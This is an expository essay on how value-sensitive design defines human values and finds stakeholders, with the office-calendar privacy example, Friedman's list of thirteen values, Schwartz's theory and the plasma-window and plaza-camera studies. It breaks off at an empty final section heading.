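# Human values in technology design: how they are defined and how value-sensitive design puts them into practice

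## What a value is, and how the question entered technology design

Value-sensitive design is a method for taking account of human values while a technology is being designed. Batya Friedman, a researcher at the University of Washington, began it with several colleagues in the 1990s. They worked mostly on computer systems, though engineers have since tried the method on wastewater treatment and wind farms. The problem it addresses arises even in ordinary software. Many organisations use an online calendar that shows colleagues the details of one another's appointments. Friedman, Kahn and Borning point out in *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems* (2006) that such a calendar makes it easy to hold people accountable but leaves them little privacy.

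A design can affect people's values without anyone intending it. Suppose a programmer makes a shared calendar display the title, place and guests of every appointment, so that meetings are simpler to arrange. A manager can then check whether an employee who missed a deadline spent the week in meetings, but can also see that the employee visits a psychiatrist on Thursdays. Accountability and privacy are both values in Friedman's sense, things that a person or group considers important in life. Here they favour different designs, so designers face a value conflict. Accountability versus privacy is the first example in Friedman and colleagues' list of typical value conflicts.

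### Price, preference and norm

In everyday speech, "value" often means price, as when a computer has a value of two thousand dollars. A calendar licence has a price too, but knowing it does not help anyone decide how much of someone's calendar their colleagues should see. A buyer can add and compare prices because they share a unit, but privacy and accountability have no common unit that everyone accepts, which is partly why conflicts between them are hard to settle.

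Preferences are harder to separate from values, because people care about both. In a 1997 passage reprinted in Friedman and Hendry's *Value Sensitive Design* (2019), Friedman mentions that she drinks tea instead of soda and recently went to a Cézanne exhibition instead of a ball game. She grants that these choices reflect personal values, but her subject is the values that concern human welfare and justice. She borrows a scheme from the psychologist Elliot Turiel, who sorted people's judgements into personal matters, which each person may settle alone; conventions, which keep social life running smoothly; and moral matters, which people defend by appeal to fairness, rights or welfare. In an office calendar, the colour of the entries is a personal matter, starting the week on Monday is a convention, and whether a colleague may learn of a medical appointment is a moral matter.

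The sorting depends on circumstances, however. In Friedman's example, wearing a bathrobe is usually a personal choice, but many people would judge wearing one to a dignitary's funeral to be disrespectful, and so morally wrong as well as a breach of convention. The choice of colours in a calendar can also become a moral matter. If red marks the people who are busy and green the people who are free, the palette raises a question of fair treatment at work for an employee who cannot tell the two colours apart. Friedman gives this kind of complexity as her reason for speaking of "human values" in general, while keeping moral values at the centre.

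"Moral" here covers fairness, justice, human welfare and virtue. Ease of use is also desirable in a computer system, but it is not a moral value in this sense. Friedman and colleagues illustrate the difference with an example from the usability expert Jakob Nielsen, a system that looks for fraudulent claims for unemployment benefit by asking applicants many personal questions and checking their answers for inconsistencies. Applicants might find the system easy to learn and use, but some would still object to it as an invasion of privacy, which usability scores do not measure.

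Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, treats values as the most general descriptions of what is desirable, and norms as statements of what it means to respect or strive for a value in a particular setting. Privacy is a value, and "Colleagues should not learn the reason for an absence unless the absent person agrees" is a norm that applies it to the calendar. A design requirement is narrower still and specific enough to check, such as "The shared view displays only the word 'busy' until the owner opens the entry to others."

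People who agree on a value can still disagree about the norm. Van de Poel finds at least three conceptions of informational privacy in the moral and legal literature, and each would lead to a different calendar design. Someone who equates privacy with secrecy will want the software to record as little as possible. Someone who equates it with control can accept full entries as long as each employee decides who reads them. Under contextual integrity, information should go only where the norms of its setting allow, so a team's secretary might properly see a medical appointment that the sales director might not.

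### What people value and what they have reason to value

Everything so far is compatible with defining a value as whatever people consider important. Van de Poel, a philosopher of technology at Delft, accepts this definition as a broad characterisation, but points out that some people find it important to treat others differently because of their gender, race or age, and that this does not make discrimination morally valuable. He thinks the idea that really motivates this kind of design work is what people have reason to value, whether or not they actually value it.

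What people consider important can differ from what there is good reason to value. Managers might consider it important to know which employees attend union meetings, but that alone is not a good reason to build software that gives them that information. Employees might care very little who reads their calendars until the firm starts planning redundancies, even though they had reason to care all along.

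Van de Poel therefore concludes that designers cannot simply accept the values that stakeholders (the people who use a technology or feel its effects) report. He does not leave the decision to designers or their clients either. He proposes that the people involved examine the stated values critically, perhaps in a joint moral deliberation, and stay open to values that no stakeholder has mentioned. Such a deliberation needs some standard for what counts as a good reason, but people disagree about standards as well as values, so the proposal leaves much unsettled.

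The gap between what people value and what is valuable is one case of an older problem, the gap between facts and values. Friedman and colleagues cite a Harris poll from 2000 in which 88% of web users wanted sites to obtain their consent before collecting personal information. Concluding from this figure that designers should build a consent mechanism requires a further premise, such as "designers ought to build what most users want", which no poll can establish. That premise is also doubtful. If the figure had been 12%, defenders of informed consent would hardly have given it up; they would more likely have replied that users did not understand what the sites were collecting. And when a majority of staff vote for a detailed calendar, the harm may fall mainly on the few who have an illness to conceal.

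Philosophers usually trace the point to David Hume, who complained in the eighteenth century that writers on morals move from "is" to "ought" without explaining how. Friedman and colleagues call this move the naturalistic fallacy and cite G. E. Moore, but Moore used the name for a different mistake, defining "good" as some natural property such as pleasure. Hume's complaint applies to a design team that derives its requirements from a survey alone, and Moore's applies to a team that defines the good design as the one with the highest satisfaction score.

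Friedman and colleagues conclude that values depend substantively on "the interests and desires of human beings within a cultural milieu". This mostly shifts the difficulty rather than removing it, because what people desire is also a matter of fact. Designers still need such facts, and one who never asks the staff anything will not find out about the psychiatrist. But the answers only give the designer reasons, which somebody still has to weigh.

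### From early warnings to a named method

Long before there was a method for designing technology around human values, Norbert Wiener worried about a related problem, the gap between what people ask a machine to do and what they want from it. Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt with an enormous stock of bottles he cannot sell. He compared it to W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in factory machinery.

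Wiener thought that speed made this worse. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, the draughts-playing programs of his day could beat the people who had programmed them. He feared that people would understand what a fast machine was doing only after it had finished, when criticism could no longer change anything. If that is right, much depends on choosing the machine's purpose well at the start. In an interview with U.S. News & World Report, he blamed the danger on "intellectual laziness" about what to leave to machines and what to keep for human beings, and on a "worship of gadgetry".

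Wiener's factory owner knows he wants a profit, but his instruction captures it badly. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the same institute, thought that things went wrong earlier, when people let technical thinking decide which questions to ask. In *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, Weizenbaum (1972) observed that an ordinary person faced with large data banks that threaten privacy might ask whether anyone needs them, while a technically minded person goes directly to how to make them safe. The question "will it work?" replaces "Is it good?" He added that "whoever dictates the questions in large part determines the answers". Security reviewers of the calendar, for example, might establish that no outsider can break in but never ask whether colleagues need to read the entries. Weizenbaum also accused the government agencies and giant enterprises that paid for much of the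 computer industry of knowing "the value of everything but the price of nothing", where "value" meant short-term usefulness and "price" meant the eventual harm to society.

According to Friedman and Hendry, by the second half of the 1980s four research communities were working on parts of the problem of how to account for human values in technology design. Computer ethics belonged mostly to moral philosophers such as James Moor, who asked in 1979 whether there are decisions that computers should never make. Social scientists in what later became social informatics studied systems already in use and found, among other things, that people worked around technical features to reassert their own values. Engineers got little practical guidance from either group.

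The other two communities did design things, but for the workplace. Researchers in computer-supported cooperative work built systems to help fairly small groups of professionals collaborate. In Scandinavia, trade unions were strong and co-determination laws gave employees a say in how firms were run. The participatory design movement there brought workers into the design of the systems they would have to use, to make the workplace more democratic. In *Ethics and Values in Design*, a review of 18 approaches, Donia and Shaw (2021) write that scholars most often associate the politicisation of design with this tradition. Their example is the UTOPIA project, in which researchers and graphic workers' unions developed tools for newspaper production together.

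Friedman and Hendry argue that this left a need for a method that engineers could use, that would work outside the office as well as in it, and that covered more values than cooperation and workplace democracy. This is the founders' own account, and it makes their contribution look needed, but the timing supports it. The personal computer, the Internet and, from 1989–1990, the World Wide Web were bringing computing into homes and schools, where a method that relied on unions and employers was much harder to apply.

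Friedman and Hendry trace the method to a 1992 paper by Friedman and the psychologist Peter Kahn on human agency and responsible computing, although Van de Poel dates its beginnings to the 1980s. The name first appeared in 1996, as the title of an article by Friedman in the magazine *Interactions*. A year later Friedman edited a volume of essays, *Human Values and the Design of Computer Technology*, in which she argued that system designers "necessarily impart social and moral values" in their work, and asked how they do so, which values they impart and whose. The US National Science Foundation funded a workshop of five people in 1999 and another of nearly thirty in 2000, and a research community formed around these workshops. By January 2018, a Google Scholar search for the method's name returned more than 3,500 works.

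Friedman and her colleagues chose the word "sensitive" after rejecting "value-centered" and "value-based" design, because those labels seemed to imply that values would dominate every other consideration. They wanted engineers to keep the technical methods that already worked and to attend to values alongside them.

### What scholars still dispute

The definition of a value is still disputed. If a value is what people consider important, a researcher can discover an office's values by studying the people in it. But if it is what there is good reason to care about, the same study identifies only candidates, and someone must then ask which of them deserve support.

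Scholars also disagree about who should identify a project's values and how. Donia and Shaw describe a debate between those who would uncover values through discussion and those who would do so through empirical research where people use the technology. For example, a design team that starts with privacy and accountability on its list might miss a concern that it would have found by first spending a month in the office where the technology is used.

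In *Values in Technology and Disclosive Computer Ethics*, Brey (2009) begins by asking whether computer systems can have an ethics separate from the ethics of using them. Conventional wisdom holds that they cannot, since ethics concerns human conduct. Those who side with the political theorist Langdon Winner reply that technologies themselves embody values. Suppose an office calendar displays everything, but employees can recover their privacy by typing "busy" into every entry. The two camps will disagree about whether the calendar's design harmed privacy or only the way the office used it did.

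## The founding account: values as what people consider important

Friedman and Kahn did much of their work on the method with Alan Borning, a computer scientist at the University of Washington. The three would say that both the calendar's design and the office's habits harmed privacy. Their reasons depend on what they mean by a value.

### From morning tea to ethics and morality

In 2006 Friedman and colleagues defined a value as "what a person or group of people consider important in life". Their examples include children, clean air and good science, but also nice manners and morning tea. These have little in common except that somebody cares about them. In 1997 Friedman had excluded her own tea-drinking from the values she was studying, so the 2006 definition is much wider than her original subject.

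A definition this broad lets a design team start work without first settling what morality requires, and it keeps the team from dismissing a concern just because it is not a moral one. Friedman and Hendry describe a project in which the researchers Mok and Hyysalo studied whether Aalto University in Finland could put solar panels on the Dipoli, a heritage building whose roofline is a key part of the architecture. The angle of the panels to the sun affected both how much energy they would produce and how the roofline would look. The researchers arrived at the idea of "subtle visibility", a compromise that would preserve the look of the roof and still produce substantial energy. A team that counted only justice and welfare as values would have found it hard to explain why it shouldn't angle every panel to produce the most energy.

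The disadvantage is that the 2006 definition doesn't rank privacy above tea. Another passage in the chapter addresses this by describing the method as covering all values, "especially those with moral import". In their 2019 book, Friedman and Hendry moved the emphasis into the definition itself, defining a value as "what is important to people in their lives" and adding "with a focus on ethics and morality". *Towards Value-Sensitive Learning Analytics Design* (2018) had already used this wording, probably taking it from Friedman, Hendry and Borning's *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (2017).

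The revision closes a loophole in the 2006 sentence, which, taken alone, would let a firm ask its customers which colour scheme they liked and call the result value-sensitive design. The revision also drops the verb "consider". This change may be only stylistic, but something can be important to people who have never considered it, as calendar privacy was to the employees before the redundancies.

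The new wording leaves open which ethics designers should focus on. Friedman and Hendry expect each project to decide. They mention Buddhist principles as one possible source and care ethics, which starts from relationships of care and dependence, as another. They report that some moral philosophers find the definition too vague, while researchers who stress cultural differences think it assumes too much agreement. Friedman and Hendry think it strikes "an appropriate balance", but complaints from both sides do not show that a definition is right.

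Their reasons for leaving the matter open are mostly practical. The Tech Policy Lab's *Podcast explores value sensitive design with its creators* (2026) reports that Friedman summed up many engineers' reaction as "I'm not a moral philosopher." In *Value sensitive design as a formative framework*, Hendry, Friedman and Ballard (2021) argue that a method with too little detail leaves designers without guidance, while one with too much ignores what is particular about each case. They compare their method to a compass. But a compass helps people who already know where they want to go, and the definition's only guidance on that is the phrase "ethics and morality".

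Both versions are also human-centered, since clean air or a river counts only if people care about it. Friedman and Hendry acknowledge that their framing privileges human beings, but they do not resolve how designers should take account of other species or the Earth.

### A list of thirteen values

Friedman and colleagues made a table of thirteen values that often matter in system design, to help designers notice values they might otherwise miss. Shortened versions of their working definitions follow.

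| Value | Working definition |
|---|---|
| Human welfare | Physical, material and psychological well-being |
| Ownership and property | A right to possess, use and manage an object or information, earn income from it and bequeath it |
| Privacy | A right to decide what information about oneself reaches others |
| Freedom from bias | The absence of systematic unfairness to individuals or groups |
| Universal usability | Success for everyone in using information technology |
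| Trust | Expectations between people who can show good will and suffer betrayal |
| Autonomy | The ability to decide, plan and act towards one's own goals |
| Informed consent | Voluntary agreement by a competent person who has received and understood the relevant information |
| Accountability | The possibility of tracing actions to a particular person or institution |
| Courtesy | Polite and considerate treatment |
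| Identity | People's understanding of who they are over time |
| Calmness | A peaceful and composed state of mind |
| Environmental sustainability | Ecosystems that meet present needs without compromising future generations |

Most of the first nine values come from two traditions in moral philosophy: deontology, which is concerned with duties and rights, and consequentialism, which judges actions by their results. The last four are included because of their connection with system design.

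Even a working definition can narrow a value in advance. The definition of privacy describes "a claim, an entitlement, or a right" to determine what others learn about oneself. Among the conceptions Van de Poel distinguishes, this is the control conception, so a team that copies the definition has already passed over secrecy and contextual integrity. The definition of accountability requires only that actions "may be traced uniquely" to whoever performed them. In ordinary speech, accountability also means that people can be made to explain their actions. A manager may be able to trace a cancelled meeting to one employee but have no way to make that employee explain it.

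Trust is an example of how much the choice of definition can matter. The US Computer Science and Telecommunications Board used "trustworthy" for systems that perform as expected in areas such as security and reliability. Friedman and her colleagues use "trust" only for people who are vulnerable to harm from others but believe those others would not harm them. By the Board's standard, a calendar that never crashes or leaks is trustworthy, but employees might still not trust their managers with the information it displays.

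Friedman and her colleagues revise these definitions when a project gives them reason to. While redesigning how a web browser handles cookies, the small files that let sites recognise returning visitors, they ran tests that led them to add a condition to informed consent. They added this condition, which they called minimal distraction, because people who face constant requests for permission may start answering without thinking.

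Friedman and colleagues offer the table as a prompt and say it is "definitely not intended as a complete list". They name humour, loyalty and musicality among the many values they left out, and acknowledge that some of the thirteen values listed overlap. Informed consent, for example, protects privacy and supports autonomy.

Friedman and Kahn published an earlier list in 2003, which had twelve values and did not include courtesy. Design projects then gave values little attention, and they also wanted the list to establish that values have "a distinct claim on resources in the design process". Their wording could be read as giving this claim only to the twelve, but Friedman and Hendry later explained that it meant human values in general. The correction matters because people can easily treat a list meant as a prompt as a checklist, which is one reason some critics object to drawing up any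 list in advance. Friedman and Hendry accept that a list can privilege the values on it, but reply that without one, every project would have to identify and define its values from scratch.

### Features and goals

Friedman and colleagues hold that a technology's features support some values more readily than others, while its actual use depends on people's goals. A screwdriver, for example, is good for turning screws and will do for digging up weeds, but it works poorly as a pillow. They call this the interactional theory and reject two simpler ones. In the endogenous theory, designers build values into a technology, which then keeps them wherever it is used. In the exogenous theory, social forces determine how a technology affects values, and the technology merely transmits those forces.

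A case that Friedman and Hendry describe shows what the simpler accounts leave out. Records of campaign contributions in the United States have long been public, but people used to have to visit the building that stored them. As civic offices put these records online, donors lost some privacy, even if nobody's attitude to privacy changed. A defender of the exogenous theory can reply that officials chose to publish the records online, but that choice had this effect only because an online search takes so much less effort than a trip to a records office.

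In the other case, a newspaper's new computer system let editors open reporters' files without asking or telling them. Some reporters saved their drafts under obscure names to keep unfinished work hidden. The system's features favoured the editors, but reporters pursuing their own goals partly offset that advantage.

People also change the technology itself over time. In some organisations, strict hierarchies have led to email systems that let staff write to their bosses and perhaps a level or two higher, but no further, which in turn reinforces the hierarchy.

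The interactional theory suits the founders' definition of a value. If values are what people consider important, software cannot have values of its own, because it does not consider anything important. It can only help or hinder people in getting what they care about. Friedman and Hendry write that features can embody values "at least to some extent", but this could mean that the features favour what certain people care about.

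One weakness of the theory is that it fits almost any outcome. A theorist can credit employees' goals if they keep their privacy and blame the features if they lose it. Testing the theory would require a prediction made beforehand, for example that fewer employees will hide their appointments if hiding one takes five clicks instead of one. Without such predictions, the theory is most useful as advice to study both the features and the people who use them.

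### Universal values and local forms

Friedman and colleagues start from "the psychological proposition that certain values are universally held", which means that people in every society consider some of the same things important. They add that the way people express these values varies with culture and period. For example, Inuit living in an igloo, which has no separate rooms, have conventions that secure some forms of privacy, whereas most Western households rely on walls and doors.

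How much researchers find a value varies between places depends on how they describe it. Privacy varies a great deal when described as a particular act, such as knocking before entering, but looks much the same in many places when described abstractly, as some protection from the attention of others. A team designing an office calendar for another country should therefore expect employees to care about privacy, but not assume they would protect it by hiding entries. In some offices, a shared understanding that nobody looks at other people's entries might be enough.

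Friedman and colleagues insist that the proposition is empirical, not philosophical. They base it on psychological and anthropological studies of what people value, so further studies could refute it, and it does not imply that everyone ought to hold these values. They also apply it only to certain values and accept that others belong to particular cultures.

The proposition is hard to test, however, because researchers who find a society without a particular form of privacy can always move to a more abstract description that the society does fit. To prevent this, they would have to say beforehand what would count as the absence of privacy. The table's definition could serve as the standard, but the igloo example is not enough to meet it, because it shows only that people observe some conventions, not that they recognise a right to control information about themselves.

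By 2019 the claim that some values are universal had become more cautious. Friedman and Hendry write that their method offers no "definitive answer" on whether such values exist, yet in the same passage they call well-being, dignity and justice "values of a universal nature". This is unlikely to satisfy critics who suspect that the claim rests on Western assumptions.

### Schwartz's theory of basic values

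Many software engineers take their account of values from psychology instead. Shalom Schwartz, a social psychologist, treats values as broad goals that guide people's choices across many situations. He sorts them into ten types: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Some researchers combine his theory with the founders' method. *Human Values in Mobile App Development* (2021), a study of farming apps in Bangladesh, presents both.

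Schwartz's types form a circle, as Pfister, Breu and Vierhauser explain in *HM-Req* (2026). Neighbouring values are compatible, and values become more opposed the further apart they lie. National security, a security value, opposes freedom, a self-direction value. The founders' table has no such structure. Friedman and Hendry compare values to the threads of a spider's web, where touching one affects others, but one cannot predict from this comparison which values will clash.

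Pfister and colleagues use the circle to look for conflicts in systems that monitor people. In their example, a factory tracks its workers by GPS to warn them when they enter a dangerous area. A worker who does not want to be identified chooses freedom. A manager who wants to know who was accountable for an accident chooses authority, a form of power. The product owner, who wants to protect the workers' health, chooses a security value. The software takes the positions of Schwartz's 56 original values on a two-dimensional map, measures the distance between each pair and rescales it to a score from 0 to 1. The worker and the manager get 0.55, which is in the top quarter of possible scores, and the manager and the product owner get about 0.27.

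Pfister and colleagues call the score a naive baseline and intend it only to show which disagreements people should discuss first. Even for that purpose it is limited, because it depends entirely on the values people choose. Unless they change their choices, it stays at 0.55 whether the system stores the worker's name for years or only sounds an alarm. Friedman and Hendry expect a conflict to depend on the design as well. They point out that an isolated local network with no internet connection can provide both privacy and security, which often conflict.

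The two accounts also cover different things. Friedman and colleagues count morning tea as a value, but it is too specific for Schwartz, whose theory deals with the broader goals behind it, such as pleasure or respect for tradition. Schwartz's types include power, hedonism and achievement, which have no obvious counterpart in the table of thirteen, although they would fit the 2006 definition because many people consider them important. The table includes privacy, informed consent and accountability, none of which is among Schwartz's types.

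These differences affect what an engineer learns. Pfister and colleagues classify the manager's wish to identify people after an accident as a concern with authority. A team working from the founders' table would probably call it accountability, which sounds more respectable. Schwartz's vocabulary makes it easier to notice that someone wants power. But it helps less with design details, because an engineer who knows only that the worker values freedom cannot tell whether to delete the names, store them for a shorter time or let workers switch the tracker off.

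### Whether the broad definition fits the moral emphasis

The founders define values as anything that people consider important, but their method concentrates on ethics. A team can follow both by recording every concern and spending most of its effort on the moral ones. Friedman and colleagues leave it to each project team to consider whether moral values should take priority, for example whether a right to privacy should outweigh aesthetic preferences.

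UrbanSim, a simulation that Borning and others built to predict how cities develop over twenty years or more, shows how the combination can work. People with a stake in urban planning cared about different things, including walkable neighbourhoods, room for business expansion, property rights and short commutes. The team let them choose the indicators that matched their concerns, and decided that the model should not favour or rule out any set of these values in advance. The team also committed itself to fairness, accountability and democracy as moral values that applied to the simulation regardless of what anyone wanted from the city.

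The combination is harder to maintain when what people consider important is unjust. Suppose a landlord tells the designers of a tenant-screening system that families from a certain minority should not get flats, and says this is fair to existing tenants. In Turiel's scheme this is a moral judgement because the landlord appeals to fairness. If "a focus on ethics and morality" means attention to moral subjects, his view belongs at the centre of the project. If it means attention to what is morally good, the designers should reject his view, but then they need a standard other than what he considers important.

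Friedman and Hendry clearly intend the designers to reject it. They argue that their method "nudges" people towards well-being, dignity and justice, partly by making them consider everyone a system affects, including people who never use it. The nudge would probably work here, because the families have so much at stake. But Friedman and Hendry admit that identifying the people affected does not determine how designers should weigh one group's interests against another's.

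If most of the neighbourhood agreed with the landlord, designers who still refused would be acting on their own conviction about justice. The UrbanSim team's commitment to fairness was also such a conviction, though a much less controversial one. The broad definition and the moral emphasis are therefore compatible only if designers add some moral judgement of their own, and the philosophers who ask for an ethical theory want to know what that judgement should be based on.

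## How stakeholder analysis finds the people affected and their values

Before designers can weigh people's interests against one another, they have to find out whom a system will affect and what those people care about. Friedman and her colleagues do this through three kinds of investigation, which they call conceptual, empirical and technical.

### Three investigations

In a conceptual investigation, the team reads and thinks about whom the design will affect, which values are at stake, what each value means and how much weight it should get in a conflict. In an empirical investigation, researchers study people using any social science method, from interviews to heart rate measurements. They might check, for example, whether people behave as they say they do. In a technical investigation, engineers examine how an existing technology helps or hinders a value, or build a new technology to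 support it.

Technical and empirical work can look alike, since both may involve trying out equipment. Friedman and colleagues distinguish them by what the researcher is studying. For example, some video systems that connect offices transmit a blurred picture, while others show clearly who is in and what they are doing. Working out how much each picture reveals is technical work because it studies the technology, whereas asking staff which picture they would accept is empirical work because it studies people.

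Teams often return to one investigation because of what they found in another. In the project on browser cookies, the researchers began by defining informed consent, drawing on the rules that protect human research subjects. Their five criteria include disclosure of the likely benefits and harms and a clear opportunity to accept or decline. They then used all five to examine how Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer had changed between 1995 and 1999. Users had gained more options, but neither browser showed what harm or benefit a particular cookie might bring, and a newly installed browser still accepted every cookie without notifying the user.

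The team then altered Mozilla, the open-source version of Netscape's browser, so that a sidebar listed each cookie as it arrived. Third-party cookies appeared in red and the rest in green, and users could click on an entry to manage that cookie. Trials of the new design prompted the team to add a sixth criterion, minimal distraction, to the definition. If the team had settled the definition before building anything, it might have made a browser that met the first five criteria but was too distracting to use.

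Friedman and colleagues began that project with a value, but they say a team can just as well begin with a technology or the setting where people will use it. In each case, the team soon needs to identify the people involved.

### From roles to values

Stakeholder analysis usually starts during the conceptual investigation, with a list of roles. Direct stakeholders are the people and organisations that interact with a system or its output. Indirect stakeholders are everyone else its use affects. Designers often forget indirect stakeholders. According to Friedman and colleagues, designers of computerised medical records have often thought about the insurers, hospitals, doctors and nurses who use the records, but too little about the privacy of the patients the records describe.

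The office calendar also has indirect stakeholders. A job applicant never opens the firm's calendar, but if an entry names her, an employee who knows her current boss could learn that she is looking for another job. A team that interviewed only the calendar's users would probably never hear about her.

One person can have several roles. An urban planner who uses the UrbanSim simulation to compare transport plans is a direct stakeholder, but if she also lives in the region, she is an indirect stakeholder in whatever the city decides to build. An analyst who recorded only her professional role would miss her interests as a resident. For the same reason, Friedman and colleagues changed how they use personas, the fictional characters that designers invent to stand for typical users. Designers normally create one persona for each user group, but Friedman and colleagues let one persona belong to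 several. They also warn that personas encourage stereotypes, because the designer has to give each character traits that seem to go together. A person's role also doesn't indicate how much power they have, since an assembly-line worker may have no control over a system whether or not they use it.

Next, the team lists the benefits and harms for each group. Some people, such as young children and some of the elderly, may have difficulty judging these themselves, so the founders advise finding representatives from the group or, failing that, advocates for it. The team then asks which values each benefit or harm involves. Sometimes this is obvious, as when the harm is an invasion of privacy. A better mood is harder to classify. It clearly involves psychological welfare, but it involves creativity, productivity and health only if it improves them, which has to be checked.

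Interviews are one way for the team to test what have so far been mostly guesses. Friedman and colleagues recommend a semi-structured interview, in which the researcher prepares questions but can follow up unexpected answers. The most useful follow-up is often just "Why?" For example, an elderly person dislikes the idea of video monitoring at home. Asked why, the person explains that the family may know that there are visitors, so that they don't worry, but not who the visitors are. Asked why again, the person mentions that there might be a new friend, who is none of the family's business. The designers could have taken the initial objection as a rejection of the whole system. After two more questions, they know that they might satisfy both sides by reporting that someone has visited without showing the visitor's face.

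Asking people directly what privacy means to them lets them define the problem in their own terms, but they also have ideas about privacy that they cannot easily put into words. The founders of value-sensitive design therefore suggest asking about a hypothetical situation, an everyday event, a task the researcher has set or something the person has just done. Before the interviews begin, the researcher has to decide what counts as an answer about privacy. Otherwise it will be hard to tell whether two people who object to the same camera have the same reason.

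### Room with a View

Kahn, Friedman and several colleagues carried out the whole procedure in a project called "Room with a View", to find out whether people in windowless offices would benefit from a large screen showing a live outdoor view. They put a high-definition television camera on the roof of a university building, pointing at a plaza with a fountain. In an office about 15 feet below the camera, they covered the window with a 50-inch plasma screen that showed almost the same view as the window.

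The direct stakeholders were the people in the office. Earlier research suggested that they might benefit. In a 1984 study by Roger Ulrich, for example, patients recovered better from surgery if they could see trees from their beds than if they could see a brick wall. The researchers therefore listed physical health, emotional well-being and creativity as the values at stake for them. Then they asked whom else the installation would affect, and thought of the people crossing the plaza, whose recognisable faces appeared on a screen they did not know about. For these people, the values included privacy, informed consent, trust and physical safety.

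*A Plasma Display Window?* (Kahn, Friedman and colleagues, 2008) tested whether the expected benefits were real by comparing three groups of 30 people in the same office, one with the real window, one with the screen and one with a blank wall. According to a summary of the study by the Center for Health Design (2015), the participants were undergraduates who waited for five minutes, did four tasks, including proofreading and thinking of unusual uses for a tin can, and then waited again. A researcher's instructions before each of these six activities raised the participant's heart rate a little, and the team measured how quickly it fell during the first minute.

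Heart rates fell faster beside the real window than beside the blank wall, but no faster beside the screen than beside the wall. A camera recorded where participants looked. Those with the screen looked at it about as often as those with the window looked at theirs, but for less time overall. The longer people looked through the window, the faster their heart rates tended to fall, but time spent looking at the screen made no measurable difference.

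The Psychologist, a British magazine, reported that the researchers thought the most likely explanation was that participants knew the view on the screen was not real, rather than technical faults such as visible pixels or the lack of depth. The experiment cannot confirm this because only the real window let in daylight, which may itself help people recover from stress, although the researchers found that variation in the amount of light from the window made no significant difference. They also could not assign people to the three conditions at random, because the screen was hard to install and remove, so they ran all the screen sessions in the first five weeks and all the window sessions in the next five.

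People's own reports were more favourable to the screens. Newsweek (2009) described an earlier study in which people whose screens showed parkland and mountains reported greater well-being, clearer thinking and a stronger connection to nature than people without such views. The two findings are compatible, since someone can enjoy a view that has no effect on their heart rate. But a team that had only asked people how they felt would have recommended the screens more confidently than one that had only measured their recovery from stress. This supports the founders' advice to use several empirical methods together.

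The heart-rate results also weaken the case for filming strangers in a plaza, which rested partly on the health of the people indoors. Friedman and colleagues mention Boeing engineers who said they might like to build aircraft without passenger windows, to save money and fuel. Screens would be an obvious substitute, and the study of office workers would then be relevant to airline passengers too.

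### The people in the plaza

The office experiment dealt with the benefits, and *The Watcher and the Watched* (Friedman, Kahn and colleagues, 2006) dealt with the possible harms. The researchers surveyed 750 people walking through the plaza. In a short paper questionnaire, they explained that a camera was showing the fountain area live in someone's office and that faces and gestures were recognisable. Before mentioning privacy, they asked people how they felt about this, offering a balanced choice of words such as "delighted", "curious" and "violated". Most people's feelings were mild, with 85% choosing at least one neutral word, 28% a negative one and 14% a positive one.

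When asked directly in the questionnaire, 22% said the display violated their privacy. Of these, 72% wanted a law to restrict such displays, but only 36% thought the display would still violate their privacy if a large sign announced the camera. A sign is cheap, but by the criteria from the cookie project, it provides disclosure with little opportunity to decline, since people can refuse only by avoiding the plaza.

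The researchers also described seven places where the live image might appear and asked whether each was all right. The table shows the percentage who answered "not all right".

| Where the image appears | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| An office with a window in the same building | 28% | 19% |
| An office without a window in the same building | 35% | 21% |
| An apartment half a mile away | 59% | 37% |
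| An apartment in Tokyo | 57% | 35% |
| Thousands of homes in the local area | 52% | 32% |
| Thousands of homes in Tokyo | 55% | 34% |
| Millions of homes across the globe | 54% | 33% |

More women than men objected in every case. The researchers had expected the number of viewers to matter a great deal, but it made little difference. Whether the image left the university building mattered more. Among people whose answers varied from place to place, more objected to showing the image in a single nearby apartment (80%) than in thousands of local homes (66%). Perhaps one unknown person watching from an apartment seems more like a spy than a large audience does. A designer working only from general principles might have tried to solve the problem by limiting the number of screens.

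About 45% of the respondents accepted all seven displays and 16% rejected all seven. The University of Washington's *When it comes to privacy gender matters* (2006) told the press that the other 55% had expressed some concern, and that a follow-up study in Stockholm had found a similar pattern. Both 22% and 55% are fair summaries of the survey, but the lower figure is for the camera as it was, while the higher one includes hypothetical displays in Tokyo and elsewhere. Quoting either figure alone could make the public seem indifferent or alarmed.

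The researchers interviewed 120 people, half of them women, for about 20 minutes each to compare the people shown on the screen with the people watching it. Thirty were passers-by in the plaza and thirty were in the office with the screen. The other sixty were in the same office without the screen, half with the real window and half with a closed curtain, and had to imagine the screen.

Men were less concerned about the camera when they were watching the screen than when they were in the plaza. None of the 15 men watching the screen objected to showing the image in an apartment half a mile away, compared with 21% of the men in the plaza. Among women, 53% of those watching and 47% of those in the plaza objected, and overall the researchers found no difference between the two groups. Friedman and colleagues suggested that women feel more vulnerable, for example to stalking, and have this concern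 whether they are watching or being watched. The interviews fit this explanation, since people often gave physical harm, psychological well-being and lack of consent as reasons for their judgements about privacy.

The disagreement between men and women seems to concern cameras in public places, or the people who might be watching through them. Women don't seem to be using the word "privacy" more broadly than men, because the two groups agreed on questions that had nothing to do with cameras. All the passers-by considered a handwritten diary private, 93% of each sex thought it was no longer private once it was online, and slightly more than half of each thought a whispered conversation in an outdoor café was private.

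A design team would not have learned to expect this from existing research. The researchers searched 1,574 articles and conference papers on human–computer interaction from 2000 to 2004 and found 32 that reported empirical findings on privacy, none of which analysed differences between men and women. However, the interviews had only 15 people in each group of men or women, most of them aged 18 to 25. The survey is stronger evidence for the difference between the sexes than the interviews are for the effect of watching.

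The interviews are also relevant to the founders' advice to ask about hypothetical situations. None of the men who had the screen objected to showing the image in a Tokyo apartment, but a third of the men who only imagined the screen did. With so few people, the difference may be partly due to chance. A pleasant view of a fountain may also make people forget objections they would raise if they only imagined it. If so, designers cannot assume that people who try a product understand its harms better than people who only hear it described.

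### Whom to leave out

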